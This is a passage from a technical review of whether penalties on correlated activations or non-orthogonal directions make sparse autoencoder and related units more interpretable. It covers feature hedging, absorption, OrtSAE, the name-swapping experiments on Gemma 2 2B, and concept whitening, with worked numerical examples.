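On image models, the directions learned by matching pursuit overlapped more than those learned by standard sparse autoencoders, but the directions it used together on any one input overlapped less. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern on handwritten digits. They argue that one-step encoders are implicitly biased towards nearly orthogonal directions and so have difficulty extracting correlated features. A penalty on all pairs of directions would discourage the overlap that matching pursuit uses.

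### Feature hedging

Correlated factors can distort a sparse autoencoder even without a penalty on correlations or directions. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few units mixes correlated factors to reduce its reconstruction error. The paper analyses a single unit and two factors, a parent and a child. Let the parent be "animal" and the child "dog", with perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose 30% of inputs contain only "animal", 10% contain both and the rest contain neither.

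1. Let the unit's direction be at an angle θ from "animal" towards "dog". It reconstructs the part of each input that lies along this direction.
2. The squared length of that part is cos² θ for "animal" alone and (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 + sin 2θ for both.
3. The average over all inputs is 0.3 cos² θ + 0.1(1 + sin 2θ), out of an average squared input length of 0.5.
4. If the unit tracks "animal" exactly, θ is 0 and the remaining error is 0.1. The error is lowest at θ = 16.8°, where it is 0.07.

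The best single unit therefore has weights of 0.96 on "animal" and 0.29 on "dog". A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because every dog is an animal, so including "dog" never makes the unit fire on an additional input. If the two factors tend not to occur together, the unit's weight on the second is negative. Chanin and colleagues found that the unit tracked its factor correctly when the two were independent. With a unit for each factor, their autoencoder also recovered positively and negatively correlated factors, as long as neither was the parent of the other. A correlation penalty couldn't fix the one-unit case, because there is no second unit whose correlation with the first could be penalised.

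Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in sparse autoencoders trained on two small language models. They added 64 units to a trained autoencoder, continued training and measured how much further the old writing directions moved along the new ones than along random directions. This excess was much greater in narrow autoencoders, but it was still above zero at the largest width, 65,536 units. In one case, they added a single unit, which came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old unit that lost most of the component along the new unit's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used in such links.

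Widening the autoencoder causes a different problem, called absorption. A unit that seems to track US cities may not fire on New York and Detroit because more specific units fire there. Chanin and colleagues attribute absorption to the sparsity penalty, but a correlation penalty would encourage it too. If the animal unit stops firing on dogs, it fires on 8% of inputs and never together with the dog unit. Their correlation changes from 0.43 to −0.04, so a penalty on their squared correlation would become about 100 times smaller.

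### Redundant units or related factors

Correlation is often a sign of redundancy. Two units with a correlation of 0.99 probably track the same thing, but at moderate correlations the activations alone may not show whether the units are redundant. Suppose two units both detect redness, but each is wrong on 14.6% of photographs, independently of the other. They agree on 75% of photographs and have a correlation of 0.5. They fire together on 37.5% of photographs, just as the units for redness and size do. Any penalty computed only from these activations, including the one used by Roth and colleagues, treats the two pairs alike.

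To tell these cases apart, one has to look beyond the joint distribution of the activations. A simple check is to collect the inputs on which only one unit fires. If the units track redness and size, these inputs are small red tomatoes and large green ones, and a description based on some of them will predict the others. If the units are noisy copies, the inputs follow no such pattern. If the units track a parent feature and its child, such as "animal" and "dog", only the parent unit fires alone, because every dog is an animal.

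Testing the units on data where the factors are correlated differently provides stronger evidence. If the photographs contain equal numbers of all four kinds of tomato, the correlation between the units for redness and size falls to zero, but the two redness detectors remain correlated. To run this test, someone must already suspect what the factors are, as Funke and colleagues did when they changed the correlations between training and testing.

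The most direct way to test whether two correlated units are copies is to change one factor and leave the other alone. Recolouring a tomato should affect both units if they are copies, but only one if they represent related factors. This fits the view of Simon and colleagues that statistical independence does not define a factor. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) likewise characterises factors by how they act on the data. Another test is to change the units themselves. If amplifying either unit has the same effect on the network's output, and removing one does no harm while the other remains, the pair is probably redundant. If the effects differ, penalising the units' correlation is likely to make at least one of them harder to interpret.

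## What experiments show about interpretability

The experimental results are consistent with the mathematics. Penalties on activations can lower correlations and improve accuracy, but the main studies don't show that they make units easier to interpret. Penalties on directions have clearer benefits. In a sparse autoencoder, they make units less likely to miss inputs that match their descriptions, and they sometimes let researchers change one unit with less effect on the others. But automated tests of how well the descriptions fit the units give about the same scores with or without the penalty.

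### Total correlation in variational autoencoders

Variational autoencoders provided the first large test. The cloud of points that encodes each input has a mean and a spread for every unit, and the network reconstructs the input from a point drawn at random from the cloud. In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed several penalties to make the units independent:

- FactorVAE, from *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018), trains a second network to tell real combinations of unit values from shuffled ones, and uses it to estimate total correlation.
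- β-TCVAE, from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), estimates total correlation from the batch.
- DIP-VAE, from *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017), penalises covariances directly. One version uses the means of the clouds and another uses the sampled points.

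Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) compared these and other methods in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors, using 50 random starts for each setting. Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the sampled points but tended to raise that of the means, which people normally use as the representation. The exception was the version of DIP-VAE that penalises the covariances of the means.

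Noise can produce this gap. Suppose the means of two units have a correlation of 0.8 but account for only 10% of each unit's variance, and independent noise accounts for the rest. The sampled values then have a correlation of only 0.08. Their total correlation, calculated with the Gaussian formula that Locatello and colleagues used, is 0.003 nats, compared with 0.51 nats for the means. A network can therefore reduce a penalty on sampled points by adding noise, without making the means less correlated.

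Low total correlation did not lead to high disentanglement scores either. No method did consistently better than the others, not even the one that kept the means uncorrelated. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. Locatello and colleagues found no measure that reliably identified the good models without labels, so a developer who had no labels could not tell which of 50 runs had separated the factors.

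The later experiments by Simon and colleagues and by Träuble and colleagues also showed that favouring independent units isn't enough to separate the factors. But all these scores measure only whether a unit tracks one known factor, not whether a person can describe the unit or whether changing it has the expected effect.

### A penalty that compares inputs instead of units

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) applied a decorrelation penalty to language models. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to favour the answers people prefer, and added the penalty with a weight of 0.0001. Their measure of decorrelation rose more than under preference training alone, especially late in training. The variance across the units' activations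 also rose in the deeper layers, which they interpret as a sign that each input activates fewer units.

Their measure of decorrelation is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations of different inputs. It therefore compares inputs, not units. If each column of a matrix Z holds the activations for one input, the inner products between inputs are the entries of ZᵀZ. Rotating the units replaces Z with QZ, but

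(QZ)ᵀ(QZ) = ZᵀQᵀQZ = ZᵀZ.

The measure has the same value when each unit tracks one concept as it does after any rotation that mixes those concepts across units, so an increase in it can't show that the units have become monosemantic.

The theoretical link has another gap. For a linear layer, Z = WX, Yan and colleagues assume that WᵀW is a diagonal matrix D and that XᵀX is the identity matrix, and conclude that ZᵀZ = D. But ZᵀZ = XᵀDX, which equals D only in special cases, such as when all the diagonal entries are the same. If D has diagonal entries 1 and 4, and the two inputs are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the inner product of their activations is −1.5.

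Yan and colleagues calculated a separate proxy for monosemanticity from the weights and biases of GPT-2 models. The proxy rose in the earlier layers after preference training, but that experiment tested preference training without the decorrelation penalty.

### Fingerprint tokens and attention maps

The medical paper by Li and colleagues, which also contains the lemma behind the argument's central step, compares training with and without the diversity loss. It reports F1 scores for brain and heart recordings.

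| Training | Brain | Heart |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 45.80 | 58.52 |
| Reconstruction first, then labels | 50.48 | 62.66 |
| Reconstruction and diversity loss first, then labels | 51.79 | 63.51 |

The paper highlights a 13.1% improvement on the brain recordings, measured from the first row of the table to the last. Learning to reconstruct the recordings accounts for about four fifths of the gain on both datasets. The diversity loss adds 1.31 points on the brain recordings and 0.85 on the heart recordings.

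These smaller gains are probably real. Li and colleagues give no standard deviations for the reconstruction-only scores in the middle row, but the full method's were 0.74 and 0.34 over five runs. If the reconstruction-only scores vary as much, the gains are about 2.8 and 4 standard errors. This is reasonable evidence that the diversity loss helps classification, but it doesn't show what the tokens represent.

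Li and colleagues assess interpretability using attention maps, which show which parts of a recording a token draws on and which tokens a classifier uses. Their clearest example uses artificial signals, each containing sudden drops in amplitude, short bursts of oscillation, or neither. After training, one token's attention aligned with the drops and another's with the bursts.

Li and colleagues attribute this specialisation to the diversity loss and write that it emerges "without explicit supervision". The encoder learned without labels, but they then used labels naming the type of disturbance to train a classifier that chooses among the tokens, so the labels helped determine which token received most attention for each class. They also designed the dataset to encourage a token that responds to disturbances. No signal contains both drops and bursts, so the test can't show whether the two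 tokens stay separate when both occur.

The most important missing control is the same set of attention maps from an encoder trained only to reconstruct. Li and colleagues had already trained such encoders for the brain and heart recordings. If those encoders' tokens specialise equally well, the specialisation comes from the architecture, in which separate queries read from the signal, rather than from the diversity loss. The attention maps also need a quantitative test, such as how often a description like "responds to bursts" correctly predicts a token's attention on new recordings.

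Intervening on the tokens would be even more convincing. The decoder reconstructs a recording from the tokens alone, so a researcher could replace the "burst" token with one from another recording and check whether only the burst changes.

The heart recordings have a similar problem. In one example, the dominant token attends to the main spike of the heartbeat in a patient with right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Li and colleagues say the hallmark of this condition is an M-shaped spike in electrode channel V1, but the example shows channel V6. The main spike is also the most prominent part of an ordinary heartbeat, so attention to it is weak evidence that the token has isolated a sign of disease.

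### Absorption and composition in sparse autoencoders

In sparse autoencoders, direction penalties target two faults. One is absorption, in which a specific unit activates in place of a general one on some inputs. The other is composition, in which one unit represents a combination of independent concepts, such as "red square", in place of separate units for "red" and "square".

A small example shows why the sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Let "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions a and d of length 1, so that an input about a dog is a + d. An autoencoder can reconstruct this input exactly in two ways:

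| | Separate concepts | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the animal unit | 1 | 0 |
| Activation of the dog unit | 1 | 1.41 |
| Writing direction of the dog unit | d | (a + d)/√2 |
| Sum of activations | 2 | 1.41 |
| Cosine between the units' writing directions | 0 | 0.71 |

Absorption activates one unit instead of two and lowers the sum of the activations, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The animal unit then fires on cats and horses but not on dogs, so "animal" describes it poorly. Switching the unit off to remove animals from the model's processing would also fail to remove dogs.

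The last row of the table shows why a direction penalty might help. The absorbing unit contains part of the animal direction, so its cosine with the animal unit is high. Composition also produces high cosines. If the "red" and "square" directions are perpendicular, a "red square" unit has a cosine of 0.71 with each.

The proposal to use orthogonality in this way dates from 2024. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* describes Till's argument that a dense activation vector can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, and that an autoencoder may therefore fail to recover the true features if its directions aren't nearly orthogonal.

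However, the penalty has to act on the right directions. Suppose concept A is (0, 1) and concept B is (1, 0). Three units can detect "A only", "both" and "B only" using the reading directions (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) with suitable offsets. Each pair of reading directions is either perpendicular or opposite, so a penalty on positive cosines would be zero. The writing directions are (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the middle one has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the others.

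### OrtSAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, turned the idea into a practical training method. At each step, the program:

1. divides the autoencoder's 65,536 units at random into eight groups of 8,192;
2. finds the highest cosine between each unit's writing direction and any other in its group;
3. squares these values, averages them and adds the result to the loss with a weight of 0.25.

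The penalty concentrates on each unit's nearest neighbour. This is more suitable than penalising the average squared cosine, which cannot fall far below its value for random directions because of the Welch bound. Any two units fall into the same group about once every eight steps, so the penalty can frequently push apart a pair that is too similar.

Korznikov and colleagues compared OrtSAE with BatchTopK, a standard sparse autoencoder that keeps only the largest activations in each batch. They tested both on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. With an average of 70 active units per input, OrtSAE had 65% less absorption and 15% less composition than BatchTopK. The table gives their results for layer 20, including those for the matryoshka autoencoder described earlier.

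| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Average cosine with nearest neighbour | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |

In this layer, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 57% and reconstructed activations almost as well. Its directions were also about as orthogonal as random ones, for which the average cosine with the nearest neighbour would be about 0.09. The matryoshka autoencoder's directions were less orthogonal than OrtSAE's, but it had one sixth as much absorption. The pattern was the same in Llama 3 8B, a larger model, where absorption was 0.148 for BatchTopK, 0.070 for OrtSAE and 0.022 for the matryoshka version. So making directions more orthogonal reduces absorption, but the matryoshka training structure reduces it further.

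The composition score is the share of variance in a sparse autoencoder's writing directions that a second sparse autoencoder, trained on those directions, reconstructs. It comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), in which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained such a second autoencoder and found that many units break down into combinations of others, often in ways that people can interpret. Korznikov and colleagues gave the second autoencoder a quarter as many units as the first, and it used four of them on average for each direction.

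Even if the directions had nothing in common, the second autoencoder could score about 0.25 by copying a quarter of them and leaving out the rest. Compared with that baseline, the fall from 0.490 to 0.340 is large. But spreading directions apart makes them harder to reconstruct from shared parts whether or not it makes their meanings simpler, and random directions would also get a low score.

The claim that OrtSAE finds 9% more distinct features has a similar problem. The figure comes from a comparison in which 9% of OrtSAE's units had a cosine below 0.2 with every BatchTopK unit, while 1.5% of BatchTopK's units had a cosine below 0.2 with every OrtSAE unit. This shows that the penalty moves some directions into regions that BatchTopK leaves empty. But almost every random direction would also count as distinct by this standard, so the result doesn't establish that the new units mean anything.

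Examples of individual units give some direct evidence about meaning. A BatchTopK unit that fired only on "Queen" was close to a weighted sum of two OrtSAE units, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royalty in general. A unit for "jaw" split into units for "jaw", mouths and the letters "aw". Korznikov and colleagues chose these examples from units that OrtSAE could reconstruct almost perfectly, so they show that the penalty can separate meanings but not how often it does so.

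### How automated scoring works and what it misses

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether descriptions of the units predict when they fire. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose 1,000 live units at random.
2. Show a language model up to ten texts that strongly activate a unit, and ask for a short description.
3. Collect 50 other texts that activate the unit and 50 random ones that don't.
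4. Give the description to a separate copy of the language model and ask whether each text activates the unit.

The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%. OrtSAE, BatchTopK and the matryoshka autoencoder scored similarly at every sparsity level tested. By this measure, the penalty did not make the units easier or harder to describe.

However, the test is poorly suited to detecting absorption. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and 2% mention a dog. If the dog unit absorbs every dog input, the animal unit fires only on the remaining 8%. Of 50 random inputs on which the animal unit does not fire, only about one will mention a dog. The description "animal" gives the wrong answer for that input, which lowers the score by one percentage point. The equal scores therefore don't rule out a real improvement in how faithfully some units follow their descriptions.

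The absorption test checks for these failures directly. Part of it uses the first letters of words, which are easy to check. If a unit appears to detect words beginning with E, researchers can count the E-words for which a more specific unit, perhaps one for "elephant", fires instead. The test provides the best evidence that a direction penalty improves interpretability, although it covers a narrow range of concepts.

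A good description score doesn't show that a set of units is uniquely correct either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the units of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points. Some units, which they call orphans, had no close counterpart in the other autoencoder but were often still quite interpretable. One training run therefore misses meaningful features that another finds, so units can be interpretable without being identifiable.

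### Swapping names in a language model

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, tested whether a direction penalty makes units easier to change one at a time. The paper's later version, *Superposition Without Interference?*, is the source of the autoencoder used above to illustrate the Welch bound.

Orthogonality should help, as a short calculation shows. Adding α to unit i's activation adds α times its writing direction fᵢ to the layer. This changes the layer's component along another unit's direction fⱼ by α⟨fⱼ, fᵢ⟩, which is zero if the two directions are perpendicular. With α = 200, the value Miller and colleagues used in their main test, and a cosine of 0.1, the change is 20.

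Miller and colleagues further trained an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B on mathematics problems, using a penalty weight of 0, 0.000001, 0.00001 or 0.0001. They then inserted the autoencoder into the language model so that all information had to pass through it, and adapted the model to work with the fixed writing directions.

The main test used 12 units that each tracked a male first name, and 30 word problems about men. Whenever the original name's unit fired, it was switched off and the unit for another name was turned on. All the combinations gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 examples. With the strongest penalty, the model's answer included the new name 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without the penalty. The model's accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

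In another example, they replaced the unit for "Jerry" with one that fired on words beginning with "aqua". The model solved the same problem about a man who writes letters, but now called him Aquaman.

The penalty did not make the units easier to describe. Llama 3.1 8B, another language model, wrote a description of each unit from texts that activated it, then had to choose which of five text snippets best fitted the description. It chose correctly between 37% and 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the scores did not differ significantly between penalty weights. The test used 300 descriptions per setting, so each score has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, and the test could easily miss a difference of less than about 8 points.

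Miller and colleagues found every feature they report at the same position in all four autoencoders. They conclude that the penalty changes the geometry of the features but not the concepts they encode. So the name units had the same meanings without the penalty, and adding it mainly made them easier to use.

The results for weaker penalties are mixed. Miller and colleagues repeated the swaps with animals, such as "dog" and "rabbit", and with places, such as "park" and "library". They measured how much of the wording the output kept (higher is better) and how far the pattern of feature activations shifted (lower is better).

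| Penalty weight | Animals: wording kept | Animals: shift | Places: wording kept | Places: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.761 | 0.259 | 0.898 | 0.236 |
| 0.000001 | 0.793 | 0.243 | 0.894 | 0.246 |
| 0.00001 | 0.797 | 0.229 | 0.871 | 0.251 |
| 0.0001 | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.894 | 0.182 |

For animals, every penalty improved on no penalty, but the middle weight gave the smallest shift. For places, the two weaker penalties did slightly worse than no penalty on both measures, and the strongest clearly improved only the shift. The new animal appeared in 93.4% of answers with the strongest penalty and 90.6% without it, a much smaller gap than for names. New places rarely appeared with or without a penalty, probably because answers to word problems seldom mention where the story happens.

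Results on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, were closer to those of the main test. Stronger penalties made the new name appear more often, and the two strongest also removed the old name more reliably. Accuracy on the problems looked somewhat lower with those two penalties, but the uncertainty was too large to establish a difference.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested interventions with OrtSAE. It did no better than BatchTopK on RAVEL, a benchmark that changes one attribute of something, such as which city a text is about, and checks that others stay the same. However, it improved results by 6% on a test of removing misleading associations, such as using gender to predict a person's profession. The benefit of orthogonal directions for interventions therefore depends on the task, and perhaps on whether researchers adapt the language model to the autoencoder, as Miller and colleagues did.

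### Changes between versions of the name-swapping paper

The first version, from February 2026, reported success rates of 70.9% with the strongest penalty and 60.1% without it. The advantage grew from 10.8 to 12.7 percentage points in the later version, which also added the tests on animals, places and the smaller Llama model. Description scores were about 40% in the first version and stayed in that range.

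The paper's framing changed more between versions than its results did. The first version has "interpretable" in its title, but one of its sections is headed "The Penalty Does Not Impact Interpretability". The later title, which mentions only interference, describes the findings better.

The first version's case for interpretability was that the descriptions became more varied. Miller and colleagues used a language model to convert 1,000 descriptions into vectors and found that the vectors' average cosine similarity fell as the penalty increased. This suggests less repetition among the units. But varied descriptions can be just as inaccurate as similar ones, and the matching test found no improvement in accuracy.

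Miller and colleagues also stated in their abstract that the penalty makes the features identifiable, "ensuring the uniqueness of the decomposition". But with 20 active units per input, the uniqueness theorem discussed earlier applies only if the cosine between every two directions is below about 0.026, which the penalty does not ensure.

With the strongest penalty in the later version, the autoencoder also used only about two thirds as many units as it did without the penalty. Miller and colleagues suggest that more orthogonal directions cover the space more efficiently, so the autoencoder needs fewer of them, though they allow that the dead (unused) units could partly reflect problems in training. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* reports that a penalty on reading and writing directions greatly reduced the number of dead units. That penalty applies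 only to the top level of a hierarchy of units, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that orthogonality doesn't always have the same effect on dead units.

### When names or labels supply the meaning

In these experiments, penalties mostly improved properties that depend directly on the quantity being penalised. Lower cosines reduce overlap between units, which helps with absorption and with changing one unit at a time. Lower correlations reduce redundancy, which can help classification. Neither determines what a unit stands for. If this explanation is right, decorrelation should help most where something else already does, as is the case in two methods.

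One is the generalised additive model, which predicts a result by adding up separate functions of named inputs:

prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A generalized additive model adds up separate functions of its inputs, so a person can interpret it by plotting each function against its input. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ditschuneit and colleagues (2023) studied how concurvity, or dependence between the terms, makes these plots misleading. Suppose a model predicts the price of a tomato from two measurements of its redness that always agree. If the price equals the redness, the model can use 10 times one measurement minus 9 times the other. The predictions are perfect, but the plots suggest that one kind of redness greatly raises the price and the other greatly lowers it.

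Siems and colleagues add a penalty on the average absolute correlation between the terms. In the example, the two terms have a correlation of −1, so the penalty is lower for a model that uses only one measurement. On artificial and real data, they found that the penalty could greatly reduce concurvity with little loss of accuracy and made estimates of each input's importance more stable.

Each term here can depend only on its own input, so the rotation problem doesn't arise. A model can't replace the terms for redness and size with their sum and difference, because each of those would depend on both inputs. Training with the penalty therefore selects among models whose terms are already named by their inputs.

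Penalising correlation can still make the plots misleading if the inputs are correlated. Suppose the price is redness plus size, each with variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. If the model uses a straight-line term for each input, the terms also have a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9, however small their slopes, so the penalty favours dropping one. A model that uses only redness then explains 95% of the variance in price. Its plot is easy to read, but it attributes part of the effect of size to redness.

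The other method, concept whitening, uses labelled examples. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) introduced it in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*. A layer of an image network first whitens its units. Training then finds a rotation that makes different units respond as strongly as possible to examples of different concepts, such as "airplane" and "bed".

The tomato factors show how labels settle the matter. Let a be 1 for red tomatoes and −1 for green ones, let b be the same for large and small ones, and suppose the whitened units are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. On photographs labelled "red", a is 1 and b averages zero, so both units have an average activation of 0.71. The direction with the highest average response to these photographs is therefore (1, 1)/√2, and a unit that reads along it computes

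[(a + b)/√2 + (a − b)/√2] / √2 = a.

The labels recover redness exactly, and the only remaining perpendicular direction gives size. Whitening also contributes by keeping the units for different concepts from responding to the same variation.

Chen, Bei and Rudin found that they could replace a standard layer in an image network in this way without reducing the network's accuracy. But as described earlier, whitening makes the units uncorrelated, so they can't all match the concepts exactly if the concepts are correlated.

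Labels also give meaning only to the units they cover. In a layer with 512 units and ten labelled concepts, neither whitening nor the labels determine how the other 502 units are rotated among themselves. That rotation has 125,751 independent angles.
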